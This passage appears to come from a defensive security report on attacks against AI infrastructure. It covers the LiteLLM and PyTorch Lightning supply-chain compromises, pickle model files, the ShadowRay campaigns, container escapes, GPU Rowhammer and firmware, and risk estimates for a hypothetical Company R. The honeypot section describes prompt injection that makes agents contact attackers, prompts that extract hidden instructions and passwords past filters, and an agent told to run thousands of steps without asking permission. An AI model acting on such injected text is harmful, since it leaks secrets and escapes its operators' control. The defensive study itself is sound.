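Download counts overstate the number of victims, since one build system can fetch the same package many times a day. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the security company CloudSEK found the attack took secrets from more than 2,500 organisations.

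The main precondition for this technique is a build that doesn't pin its libraries. Pinning means naming an exact version, so that the build ignores newer ones. LiteLLM's official container image escaped the March attack because its build pinned everything. But a company can pin every library it chose and still be exposed through the libraries those libraries need. Some agent frameworks, for example, installed LiteLLM without pinning it, so a team could have received the malware without knowing it used LiteLLM.

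### PyTorch Lightning, and LiteLLM again

On 30 April attackers published two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a library for organising training runs. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* attributes this to a compromised publisher account. The malware collected developers' credentials and published infected package versions, so each victim could infect others. But the project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), still listed the cause as under investigation on 12 May. It does not name an attacker or say how long the versions were available.

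A training library is a good place for an attacker to hide malware. Company R's fine-tuning jobs have to save new versions of the model, so the malware would have permission to change the weights as well as read them.

LiteLLM's second compromise came in October. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, give the project's own account:

1. On 27 May someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file that contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company soon removed the file but never revoked the key.
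2. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the tool and took the GitHub token that its agents worked with. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation, and GitHub did not ask its holder for a second login step.
3. The attacker added automated jobs to LiteLLM's internal repositories. These sent out the build system's secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
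4. The attacker proposed a change that would make the release system fetch its package from a malicious repository. When they couldn't get approval, they used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.
5. On 21 October they used one engineer's token to start the release and the other's to approve it.

A release normally needs approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule the same week to ship fixes faster. Jensen and Wang point out that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

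In March the attackers had uploaded their versions straight to PyPI, so users could have noticed by checking whether a release came from the project's usual release system. In October that check would have passed, because LiteLLM's own system "built, signed and published" the malware, as LiteLLM puts it. A valid signature shows which system produced a release but not who was controlling that system. The official container images, including the one labelled "latest", also carried the malware.

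Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) describe for Microsoft how the October malware again used a startup file (*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*). The malware collected the usual cloud and SSH keys, as well as passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI coding tools and the provider keys in the gateway's database (Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*).

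LiteLLM removed the package from PyPI in under two hours and the container images in 2 hours 40 minutes. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the cloud security company Wiz as saying that, within about four and a half hours of the upload, an attacker was trying stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models each account could use. That looks like preparation for LLMjacking, although no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote, five days after the release.

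| | LiteLLM, March | PyTorch Lightning, April | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 | 1.107.0 |
| Route to publication | a publishing token leaked through Trivy | a compromised publisher account, according to Sonatype | the project's own release system, run with stolen tokens |
| Time on PyPI | 2 h 32 min (PyPI) or about 40 min (LiteLLM) | not given | 1 h 43 min |
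| Downloads | over 119,000 | not given | about 49,000 |
| Attacker | TeamPCP | not named in the advisory | unidentified |

### Who was responsible

Investigators blame the March attack on TeamPCP, which Krebs describes as a loose network of people from several criminal gangs. Its members plant malware in a tool that programmers use, steal those programmers' credentials, and use them to take over another tool, where they repeat the process. This is how the attack on Trivy led to the one on LiteLLM.

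In May the source code of Shai-Hulud, TeamPCP's self-spreading program, appeared online. The group then offered $1,000 in cryptocurrency for the largest supply chain attack carried out with it, and scored entrants by the download counts of the packages they infected. It also planned to buy the access that entrants gained. In August Australian police charged two men in their early twenties with a combined 14 offences, alleging that both were "principal participants" in the group (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*).

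The October attack came after those arrests. Both attacks on LiteLLM used a startup file, but that is weak evidence of a link, since security companies had publicly described the trick in March and anyone could have copied it. Company R is better off planning for the method than for the group. Its shortlist estimates that putting malicious code in a public library takes "weeks of work", which now looks a little high. The October attacker took 11 days from first using the exposed key to publishing the release, and someone who starts with Shai-Hulud's code and a stolen token could be faster.

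### Model files that run code

Company R built its product on a downloaded base model, and some model files can run code as soon as a program loads them. The cause is pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects, which PyTorch's traditional model files use. Loading a pickle file runs a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and an instruction can call almost any function on the machine, including one that runs a system command. An attacker can add one such instruction to a model file, and the model will still load and answer normally. In ATLAS this is Unsafe AI Artifacts, a sub-technique of User Execution.

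Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains no instructions to execute. The file begins with a header that gives the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, which the loader copies into memory. GGUF, the format that llama.cpp and Ollama use, also stores data without pickled objects. PyTorch has made its old format less dangerous by blocking calls to functions outside an approved list, which has been the default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. Earlier versions offered the same restriction as an option, but a flaw (CVE-2025-32434) let a malicious file bypass it.

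These formats solve only the problem of hidden instructions. Someone who can write to the storage folder can still replace the model's numbers, and a tampered safetensors model loads normally. The loader can also have bugs, particularly if it is written in a language like C++, where a malformed file may corrupt memory. Some models on Hugging Face also come with separate Python files, which a user has to trust before the model will work. A team that checks only the file extension would miss these files.

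There is some evidence from outside the laboratory, but not much. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face that could run harmful code when loaded, including one that opened a connection that let its author control the machine. Some may have been researchers' experiments. At Company R the production model is in safetensors, but the earlier versions in the same folder are pickle files. An intruder who could write to that folder might alter one of these files and wait for the engineers to revert to it. The forgotten key on the test server gives access to the folder, but nobody has checked whether it allows writing.

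### The attacks on Ray

Attackers have been breaking into Ray clusters since at least late 2023. Ray accepts jobs, which are code for the cluster to run, through a web interface. The interface the attackers found required no login, so anyone who could reach it could run any code on the cluster. In March 2024, Oligo Security disclosed the first campaign, ShadowRay, in which attackers used thousands of exposed servers to mine cryptocurrency and steal secrets and data.

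*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers. Oligo noticed it in November 2025, but it may have begun in September 2024. The attackers sent out small jobs that made any vulnerable server contact them, so they didn't have to check each one. Once inside a cluster, they used Ray's own scheduler to start their program on every machine. They kept to about 60% of the processing power to avoid slowing the owners' work too obviously, and they named their miner after ordinary Linux processes. One cluster's dashboard reported no GPU activity while 23.9 GB of GPU memory was in use.

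The campaign came in waves because the attackers kept their malware on public code-sharing sites. GitLab removed their account on 5 November, and five days later they were working from a GitHub repository. When that repository was taken down on 17 November, they opened another the same day. Infected machines checked for a new version of the malware every 15 minutes. Wiz's *Cryptomining campaign exploiting exposed Ray AI infrastructure* reports that the attackers also took source code, AI models and datasets, and used captured clusters to look for other clusters to attack.

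Lumelsky and Elbaz give two figures for the number of exposed Ray servers, more than 230,000 and more than 200,000. Both are up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some are honeypots, but the growth is still striking for a weakness that had been public for almost two years.

Ray's developers did not treat the missing login as a flaw. They argue, and state plainly in their documentation, that Ray exists to run its users' code, is meant for a strictly controlled network, and must be secured by whoever installs it. The weakness nevertheless has an official record, CVE-2023-48022, which is marked as disputed. Lumelsky and Elbaz accept that the design is safe on a trusted network that the internet can't reach.

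The developers' argument holds for a cluster that an expert has set up behind a firewall. It is weaker as a general policy, because the growth in exposed servers suggests that many users never read the warning or didn't act on it. This was worse in 2025 because there was no corrected version, so a company that finds its weaknesses by looking for outdated software had no update to install. A network also can't be trusted once an intruder takes over a single machine on it.

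That last point applies to Company R. Its engineers check for Ray and find it on the three fine-tuning servers, where the training software had started it automatically. It can't be reached from the internet, but it accepts jobs from any machine on the servers' internal network, including the twelve that handle customers' requests.

Hive Pro's *ShadowRay Strikes Back* maps the second campaign to ATT&CK techniques including Cron, Masquerading, Ingress Tool Transfer and Resource Hijacking. All four also appear in the mapping of the attack on the LiteLLM gateway. The attackers got in by different routes, but a company could look for both attacks with much the same checks.

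### Containers and their images

A container on a GPU server needs more access to the machine than most containers do, because its program has to reach the GPU and its driver. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit provides this access. It runs on the host with administrator rights and prepares each container as it starts, so a flaw in it can give a container's author the same rights.

Researchers at Wiz found such a mistake in 2024 (CVE-2024-0132). The toolkit checked a file path before using it, and a specially built container image could change where the path led between the check and the use. The container then started with the host's whole file system mounted inside it. NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, which led to a second CVE entry (CVE-2025-23359). In July 2025 Wiz described another flaw, CVE-2025-23266. A helper program on the host accepted settings from the container image, and one of those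 settings could make the program load the attacker's code with administrator rights.

To use any of these flaws, an attacker has to get the machine to run an image they chose. Some cloud services let customers run their own images on shared GPU servers, where one customer could have read another's models. Company R rents whole servers, so an attacker would first have to control its scheduler, build system or image store. The engineers grade the flaws "laboratory" because researchers found them, rather than anyone investigating an attack.

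Real intruders have escaped containers by using permissions that somebody had granted too freely, without needing a flaw in NVIDIA's software. According to Datadog, two days before the March attack on LiteLLM, the same campaign was using a script that started containers with the host's file system attached. If the machine's time zone and language suggested that it was in Iran, the script deleted the host's files and restarted the machine. Otherwise, it installed a backdoor. The Kestra attacker used the Docker socket to read other containers' secrets. ATT&CK's Escape to Host technique covers escapes through excess permissions as well as software flaws, and Company R should review its permissions first.

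An attacker can also alter an image before it reaches the server. Trend Micro, a security company, contributed the first ATLAS case study of an attack on AI infrastructure through the cloud and containers. In it, the attacker tampers with a model through a container registry, a store from which servers download images. The company found more than 8,000 registries exposed on the internet, twice as many as in 2023. About 5,600 of these (70%) gave outsiders write access, which would have let them replace images. The registries held 1,453 AI models in total.

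The survey is better evidence than the case, which Trend Micro calls "based on a real-world data poisoning attack" without naming a victim. Company R therefore grades the technique "laboratory", though the open registries suggest that many companies would meet its precondition. Company R doesn't know who can write to its own registry.

### GPU memory and firmware

Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same row of memory fast enough to disturb the charges in neighbouring rows, which can flip their bits. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of Toronto made the attack work on a GPU and cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit.

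One bit can do so much because of how computers store fractions. In a common 16-bit format, five of the bits hold an exponent. If the highest of these flips from 0 to 1, the number grows by a factor of 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.05 becomes

0.05 × 65,536 ≈ 3,277,

which can swamp every calculation it enters.

The attack requires the attacker to run their own program on the same GPU as the victim's model and get the right part of the model next to a row they can disturb. The Toronto group succeeded on the A6000, a workstation card, with error correction switched off, and saw no flips on the A100, a data-centre chip. Error correction repairs single flipped bits, and the owners of many cards can switch it on, although Osborne correctly writes that no software patch can fix the flaw in the chip itself. Company R shares its GPUs with nobody, and an intruder already on the server could edit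 the model file much more easily. The engineers added the technique to their rejected list and will reconsider it if the company ever rents a share of a GPU.

Firmware attacks are harder to dismiss. Most servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that the cloud provider's staff use to restart or reinstall the machine remotely. Someone who alters the controller's firmware can keep control of the server even after the provider has erased the disks. In 2019 the firmware security company Eclypsium rented a server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the controller's firmware and returned the server. When Eclypsium rented the same machine again, the change was still there.

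That was a demonstration, but attackers have also targeted these controllers. In June 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA added CVE-2024-54085, a flaw that lets an intruder skip the login on a widely used controller, to its list of flaws that attackers have exploited. CISA gave no details of the victims, so outsiders can't tell whether any AI servers were affected. Company R's list of assumptions includes the landlord erasing the disks between customers but doesn't cover firmware. The engineers therefore add a sixth assumption, that the landlord also reinstalls the firmware, and mark it as unverified.

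### Company R's lower layers

The most serious path the engineers find has three steps and starts with a public software library. Company R's build files pin the libraries that the engineers chose, but not the ones those libraries need. A malicious version of an unpinned library would run on the build system, which holds a login to the scheduler. The attacker could use that login to start a container on any of the 15 GPU servers and read the weights.

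The build system runs every six hours. If a malicious version were available for 152 minutes, as LiteLLM's was in March, the chance of a build running in that time would be 152 ÷ 360, or about 42%.

| Component | Technique | Precondition on the map | Evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build system | Compromise Software Dependencies and Development Tools | builds fetch the newest version of some indirect libraries | similar: LiteLLM, PyTorch Lightning | malicious code runs with the build system's access |
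| Build system | Unsecured Credentials | a login to the scheduler is stored there | similar: LiteLLM in March | control of 15 GPU servers; theft of the weights |
| Fine-tuning servers | Python Startup Hooks | the jobs run in Python and can write to the weight storage | similar: LiteLLM in March and October | theft of the weights or tampering with them |
| Fine-tuning servers | Exploitation of Remote Services | Ray accepts jobs without a login from the internal network | similar: ShadowRay, though those servers were open to the internet | the attacker runs code on three GPU servers |
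| Weight storage | Unsafe AI Artifacts (ATLAS) | earlier versions are pickle files; unverified: the test server's key may allow writing | inferred; JFrog found such files on Hugging Face | code runs on a GPU server when the engineers load an old version |
| Container registry | Implant Internal Image | unverified: outsiders or too many staff may be able to write to it | laboratory: Trend Micro's case study | a tampered model or hidden code in every new container |
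| Containers | Escape to Host, through excess permissions | unverified: some containers may run with full privileges | similar: the March campaign, Kestra | control of the host |
| Containers | Escape to Host, through a flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit | the attacker can already start an image; unverified: some servers may run an old version | laboratory: Wiz | control of the host |
| Rented servers | Component Firmware | unverified: the landlord may not reinstall firmware between customers | laboratory: Eclypsium; CISA reports attacks on controllers but gives no details | control that survives a full reinstallation |

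## Estimating which attacks are likely

Company R's two tables of techniques have 23 entries, more than four engineers can deal with at once. The tables show which techniques are possible at the company and whether anyone has used them elsewhere. Like the maturity levels in ATLAS, they don't show how often the techniques are used. To decide what to work on first, the engineers need to estimate roughly how likely each attack is in a given year and how much it would cost.

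Nobody publishes figures for how likely each attack on AI infrastructure is, so engineers have to estimate this from decoy systems, lists of exploited flaws, scores that predict exploitation, incident reports and counts of techniques. Each source covers some kinds of attack well and leaves others out. Engineers also have to separate how often attackers try something from how often it works, and most of the public evidence is about attempts.

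### Attacks on decoys

Elzer and colleagues ran four imitation Ollama servers for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026. Two were in a commercial cloud in Frankfurt and two on a university network. Their software, Ollure, does not run a language model. At each site, a simple version gave every prompt the same reply, while a more elaborate one did basic sums, repeated words on request and kept track of the models each visitor had installed. Both versions waited a realistic time before answering, including almost a minute to "load" a model that was not in memory.

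The decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79% were requests for information such as the service's version number or its list of models. Another 19% were prompts to a model, usually trivial ones like multiplying two small numbers, which suggests that visitors were checking whether a real model would answer. The remaining 1.4% (3,983 requests) were attempts to download, upload, create or delete models.

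That small group included many of the clearest attacks. Some visitors told the server to fetch a "model" from an address inside its own network, where cloud machines can look up temporary login details. Others gave file paths instead of model names, to check whether the server had files such as cloud credentials or SSH keys. Attackers put commands for installing mining software into the settings of new models, and 29 requests created models under the names of well-known ones. Some requests contained what Elzer and colleagues call "begware", which changes a model's instructions so that it asks for a Bitcoin donation.

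Attackers also used prompts to ask for the model's hidden instructions, host names and passwords, sometimes in French or another language to get past filters, and to try to make the model read and write files. Visitors made 501 requests to download "abliterated" models, which are altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests, but only 19 prompts asked for anything harmful.

Elzer and colleagues sorted the attempts by ATLAS tactic and found examples of all but two of the 16, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement. An intruder can't gain more rights on an imitation server or use it to reach other machines, so the absence of these tactics isn't evidence that they are rare. The study also excluded attacks on training.

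Counting requests gives different results from counting addresses. The list of models received about twice as many requests as the main prompt interface (102,795 against 52,994), but from slightly fewer addresses (979 against 1,013). One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of the total. Attempts to download models came from only 45 addresses, and 94% of the attempts went to just one of the four decoys. Counting addresses gives a better idea of how many attackers would try something, although one attacker can use several addresses. Some visitors were also harmless scanning services, such as Shodan and Censys, whose requests can look just like the first step of an attack.

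Session totals can overstate how many criminals are attacking AI servers. GreyNoise, a company that tracks internet scanning, recorded 91,403 sessions on its own Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses produced 80,469 of them (88%) within eleven days. Those sessions were searches for misconfigured servers that would pass requests on to paid models, and GreyNoise believes a professional attacker was building a list of targets. In another campaign, visitors tricked servers into contacting outside addresses. GreyNoise thinks they were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, who report flaws to companies for payment.

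Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* covers more kinds of software, including LiteLLM, Langflow and the retrieval database ChromaDB. It gives no totals, so it shows that certain attacks happen but not how often. Some intruders knew LiteLLM well enough to read the gateway's master key from the running program's memory, because no file on the disk contained it. Others used what Wiz calls "blind prompt injection", in which the attacker tells an AI agent to contact an outside address and learns from the contact that the agent has obeyed. Wiz didn't capture these prompts, so it reconstructed their likely wording from the commands that followed. Attackers installed mining software through several of these products.

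Zenity counted nearly 10,000 attack attempts on its decoys. Almost 3,000 targeted a single flaw in LiteLLM that lets an attacker make the gateway send out its own keys. Zenity also saw one group that had run out of paid credit use a decoy as a backup supplier of AI for its agents. Another attacker used a decoy to run Strix, an AI agent for security testing, against a French online shop, with instructions to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. Ollure recorded no such use, perhaps because it had no model that could do such tasks.

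| Decoys | Software they imitated | Period | Total | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elzer and colleagues | Ollama | 84 days, June to September 2026 | 290,887 interactions | harmless scanners are in the total |
| GreyNoise | Ollama | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 sessions | two addresses made 88% of them |
| Wiz | LiteLLM, Langflow, Ollama and others | 90 days | not given | no way to tell how common each attack was |
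| Zenity | inference servers, gateways and agents | not given | nearly 10,000 attack attempts | Zenity sells products that detect such attacks |

These totals can't be meaningfully added together or ranked, because interactions, sessions and attack attempts are different things. But these studies and Pillar's all found that strangers constantly probe exposed AI servers, and that some of them want keys or free computing power. If Company R leaves a system open to the internet, the chance that someone tries to misuse it within a year is close to 1.

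However, decoys are a poor measure of attacks that don't start with an internet scan. An insider already has a login to the real system, so they have no reason to visit a decoy. A competitor who wants Company R's weights will target Company R, not an anonymous server. A poisoned package reaches whoever installs it, so a decoy that merely imitates LiteLLM would not have recorded any of the 49,000 downloads of October's malicious release. If Company R ranked its risks by decoy traffic, it would put open ports at the top and estimate the chance of weight theft as zero.

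### How soon attackers use a new flaw

Decoys are more useful for measuring how soon attackers start using a newly published flaw. LMDeploy is an inference server with far fewer users than Ollama or vLLM. On 21 April 2026 GitHub published a warning about the way it loads images. If a user gave the server a web address instead of an image, it would fetch whatever was there, even from the operator's internal network. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that someone tried this on one of the security company's decoys 12 hours and 31 minutes later. In eight minutes the attacker sent ten requests, looking for cloud credentials, two kinds of database and an administration page. Nobody had published working attack code, but Sysdig thinks the warning gave enough detail to write it, since it named the file and the missing check.

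Four days later, an attacker tried to exploit a flaw in LiteLLM's login check that let anyone query the gateway's database. In *CVE-2026-42208*, also written for Sysdig, Clark (2026) reports that the first attempt came 36 hours and 7 minutes after the warning appeared in GitHub's main database. The attacker went directly to the three tables most likely to contain keys. Clark found no sign that the attacker obtained or used a key.

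Both delays are longer if measured from when the developers published each warning on their own project's page, several days earlier. By that measure, the delay was about 3 days and 12 hours for LMDeploy and 5 days and 7 hours for LiteLLM. The time of the first attack is also uncertain. Sysdig set up its LMDeploy decoy only after the main warning appeared, so attackers may have reached other servers sooner.

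Zenity saw attacks on a different LiteLLM flaw within five days of its publication. According to Wiz, attackers often begin as soon as a fix appears in a project's public code, before the flaw has a CVE number. This suggests that attacks start within hours or days, even against software that few people use.

*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites data from the Zero Day Clock project showing that the average time to exploit fell from 2.3 years for flaws published in 2018 to about three hours for those published in 2026. The downward trend is probably real, but the 2026 figure is misleading because it covers only part of the year and can't yet include flaws that attackers first exploit later, such as in 2028. The project also counts a flaw as exploited once someone publishes a way to exploit it, which may not be when attacks start.

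### Lists and scores of exploited flaws

Companies that want to know which flaws attackers use usually start with CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. According to *ThreatLens* (2026), a flaw must have a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear fix to be listed. These requirements keep out false alarms but also keep the catalogue short. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,590 entries in total, whereas *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence that attackers exploit around 12,000 different flaws every month.

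Many weaknesses in AI infrastructure, such as a forgotten storage key or a workflow tool that every employee can open, could never appear in the catalogue because they have no CVE numbers. New flaws in AI software may also not be listed soon enough to be useful. When Sysdig published its reports, CISA had listed neither the LMDeploy flaw nor the one in LiteLLM's login check. In June 2026, it did list CVE-2026-42271, one of the two flaws that may have given the attacker access in Microsoft's LiteLLM case.

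The date of a listing is also a poor guide to when attacks began. *TIBlender* (2026) lists eight flaws for which public reports of exploitation appeared between 0.4 and 13.4 days before CISA listed them. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) found 1,041 exploitation dates in public records that fell on days when someone had added a large batch of entries. The attacks had started earlier, often by years.

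The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit each published flaw in the next 30 days. Version 5, released on 15 June 2026, covers more than 318,000 flaws. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, published by Empirical Security, the company behind the model, reports that version 5 scored 0.633 on a test where random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model would score 1. Version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data.

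An EPSS score is the probability that a flaw will be exploited anywhere in the world, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that Company R has a 60% chance of an attack. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that EPSS also doesn't account for a company's own protections or the damage an attack would do. A flaw with a high score might be in a program that Company R doesn't run, or on a machine that no outsider can reach.

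*Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) independently tests EPSS against CVSS, the standard score for a flaw's severity. The test assumes that a company can examine only 5% of new flaws and picks them by their scores 30 days after publication. It then counts how many of those picks CISA added to its catalogue in the next 180 days. For flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, EPSS picked 16 of the 40 that CISA later listed, and CVSS picked 5. For the first quarter of 2026, CVSS picked 4 of 11 and EPSS picked 3. The 2026 result could have gone either way, because so many flaws share a CVSS score of 9.8 that the tie-breaking rule chose most of the CVSS list.

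Even with both scores, the company would have missed 21 of the 40 flaws in 2025 and 6 of the 11 in 2026. The test used version 4 of EPSS, so version 5 may do better. The test also left out the flaws that attackers exploited soonest. CISA had already listed 92 of the 2025 flaws before their 30 days were up, more than twice as many as it listed in the following 180 days.

EPSS often responds too late for these fast attacks. A week after the publication of CVE-2025-68613, a critical flaw in the workflow tool n8n, EPSS gave it a 3.5% chance of exploitation. By day 30 the estimate had risen to 64%, and CISA listed the flaw 52 days after that. *Certifying Ghosts* reports that 42% of the flaws exploited within a day had an EPSS score below 10%, and *FORGE* (2026) cites two studies in which severe flaws had low or missing scores when they entered CISA's catalogue. Company R can reasonably raise its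 estimate when a flaw has a high score or a CISA listing, but it shouldn't lower its estimate for a week-old flaw in its gateway just because the flaw has neither.

### Counts of techniques

Incident reports cover what decoys can't, including what attackers do after they get in. But like ATT&CK's entries, they exist only for attacks that someone noticed and wrote up, so they probably underrepresent thefts that are hard to notice or embarrassing to admit.

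Researchers can combine many reports to see which techniques come up most. Rahi and colleagues did this for healthcare, using ATT&CK's entries on 25 attack groups, 14 families of malware and 5 campaigns that had targeted the sector. Their 1,214 records cover 333 techniques, which they ranked by how many of these 44 used each one. Ingress Tool Transfer, the downloading of more software after a break-in, comes first with 22. PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, has 19. Exploit Public-Facing Application has 15, and Valid Accounts has 12.

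This ranking measures how many of the entries on the list used a technique at least once, not how often they used it. Ingress Tool Transfer's count of 22 is half of the entries, and a gang that used it against a thousand hospitals counts the same as a program that used it against one. Some of the counts are also unreliable. For example, the study reports 11 users of Windows Command Shell in its text but 17 in its table.

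The trends over time are weaker still. Rahi and colleagues report that techniques for gaining entry fell from 9% of the total to zero, which is hard to believe because intruders still have to get in. Their dates are when MITRE created each attacker's record, so the trend may reflect the timing of MITRE's publications. They acknowledge this limitation and that their data omit undisclosed intrusions.

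Company R can best use the ranking to check its own tables. Its servers run Linux, so PowerShell matters much less there than in a hospital full of Windows computers. Exploit Public-Facing Application and Valid Accounts are already in the tables, and their wide use elsewhere is a reason to keep them near the top. Ingress Tool Transfer was part of the attack on the LiteLLM gateway but is missing from the tables, so the engineers add it to the gateway's path.

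The study also has the opposite bias from Ollure, because incident reports mostly describe the later stages of an attack and decoys mostly record the start. None of the study's 42 top priorities is a technique for reconnaissance, the gathering of information before an attack, because an attacker's first moves leave few traces for an incident report. On Ollure, requests for information made up most of the traffic. The engineers therefore shouldn't compare a technique's rank in one source with its rank in the other.

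Another problem with counts of attacks on AI is that many of the attacks come from research papers. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) collects 93 threats, with 55 from papers, 26 from ATLAS and 12 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm. The dominant techniques include automated jailbreaks and the poisoning of models that many parties train together. Since 59% of the threats come from papers, a technique can rank highly because researchers like to study it.

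*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares the access that attackers need in published research with survey answers from 271 people who work with AI in industry. All six kinds of attack studied were possible at some companies, but researchers often assumed more access than outsiders have. In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning, which means corrupting a model through its training data, the attacker altered 10–30% of the data. Only 6.6% of respondents said that their training data was publicly accessible. In most of the papers on fooling a model with altered inputs, the attack needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported a query limit in that range. Companies that allowed queries tended to allow either fewer than 100 or an unlimited number.

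The survey has its own limits. It dates from mid-2023, and Grosse and colleagues left out people who worked only with services like ChatGPT. It asked only about access that companies knowingly give, but an intruder who has taken over a server has far more. The answers still support Company R's concern about outside software, since 48% of respondents fine-tuned models that someone else had trained and 89% used open-source code.

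### Company R's estimates

The engineers choose five attack paths and multiply the chance of each one happening in a given year by the loss it would cause. This gives the expected yearly loss, which is the average loss per year over a very long time. All the figures are invented, and the ranges in brackets show how far the engineers think each chance could be from their best guess.

| Path | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
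|---|---|---|---|
| A. An attacker exploits the gateway | 0.30 (0.10–0.50) | $400,000 | $120,000 ($40,000–$200,000) |
| B. A poisoned package runs on the build system | 0.10 (0.03–0.25) | $900,000 | $90,000 ($27,000–$225,000) |
| C. Someone uses a stolen cloud key for mining | 0.25 (0.10–0.50) | $80,000 | $20,000 ($8,000–$40,000) |
| D. Someone steals the weights | 0.01 (0.001–0.05) | $5 million | $50,000 ($5,000–$250,000) |
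| E. Someone attacks through shared GPU hardware | 0.001 (0.0001–0.005) | $5 million | $5,000 ($500–$25,000) |
| Total | | | $285,000 |

For path A, the engineers assume that attackers will try, so the chance depends on whether they find a flaw that Company R hasn't fixed. The company updates its gateway once a month. A flaw therefore stays open for about 15 days on average after a fix appears, longer than any of the delays that Sysdig and Zenity reported. The engineers expect two serious flaws a year, think each has a 50% chance of affecting their settings, and give attackers a 33% chance of reaching an affected gateway before the update. The yearly chance is then

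1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.33)² ≈ 0.30.

They estimate the loss at $100,000 in model bills, $60,000 for investigators and $240,000 in business lost once law firms learn that strangers may have read their prompts.

For path B, the engineers use their earlier estimate that a build has a 42% chance of running while a malicious version is available. Attackers poisoned LiteLLM twice in 2026 and PyTorch Lightning once, but Company R uses only some of the popular libraries and pins many of those. If attackers poison one of its unpinned libraries every four years on average, the yearly chance is 0.25 × 0.42 = 0.105, which the engineers round to 0.10.

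The other three chances are closer to guesses. The engineers have already found provider keys in a notebook and a storage key on a test server, so they assume for path C that other keys have leaked too. They have hardly any evidence for path D, because decoys can't record the theft of a real company's weights and a company that loses its weights has little reason to announce it. The only evidence for path E comes from laboratories, and Company R doesn't share its GPUs. Its chance of 0.001 allows for a mistake by the landlord, or for an engineer renting part of a GPU in a hurry.

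The engineers score whole paths because the techniques within a path depend on each other. Path A includes exploiting the gateway, reading the keys, using them at the providers and copying the prompts. If the engineers gave each of these four techniques a chance of 0.30 and a loss of $400,000, they would count the same break-in four times and get an expected loss of $480,000 instead of $120,000. Multiplying the four chances would give 0.30⁴ = 0.0081, or an expected loss of only $3,240, which is too low because it treats the steps as independent. An attacker who controls the gateway can almost certainly read its keys. The engineers should therefore estimate the chance of each later step assuming the earlier ones have succeeded.

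Paths can also overlap, so the engineers count each possible attack under only one. If a poisoned package leads to the theft of the weights, they count the attack under D, not B. If an intruder finds a cloud key on the gateway and uses it for mining, they count the attack under A.

The ranges show which parts of the ranking the engineers can trust. Path A is ahead of path B, but B would overtake it if B's chance were 13.4% instead of 10%, and Company R has no evidence that could distinguish between those two figures. Paths D and E would each overtake A at 2.4%. That is well within D's range, but it is 24 times the engineers' best guess for E and almost five times the top of E's range. The engineers can therefore be fairly confident that shared GPU hardware belongs below the gateway, but not that the gateway belongs above the weights. The losses are uncertain too, especially the $5 million,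 so the real ranges are wider than those in the table.

The total is also not what the company should expect to lose in a typical year. If the five paths are independent, the chance that none of them happens in a given year is

0.70 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 0.47,

so in almost half of all years Company R would lose nothing. Over ten years, however, the chance that someone steals the weights at least once is nearly 10%. A large cloud provider could absorb a loss of $5 million, but Company R might not survive it. The engineers therefore mark paths D and E as possible threats to the company's survival, which their average yearly cost does not show.

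## Choosing defences from the ranked list

Company R's engineers expect the five attack paths to cost the company an average of $285,000 a year. Some repairs are so cheap that the engineers make them before calculating anything else. They shut down the open test server, revoke its forgotten storage key, have the two providers replace the keys in the notebook, and convert the old pickle models to safetensors. They leave their loss estimates unchanged because they already assumed in path C that other keys had leaked, and their estimates of the other chances are too rough for these repairs to visibly change them.

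The remaining defences cost money every year, and Company R can't afford them all. To choose among them, the engineers look up the attack techniques in catalogues of defences, find the steps that several paths share, and compare what each defence would save with what it would cost.

### Catalogues of defences

Most techniques in ATT&CK come with a list of mitigations, which are measures that prevent the technique or make it harder. MITRE keeps these general. For keys stored in files, it suggests measures such as tighter file permissions and regular searches for stored passwords. These are sensible, but someone still has to work out how the gateway should get its keys instead of reading them from a file.

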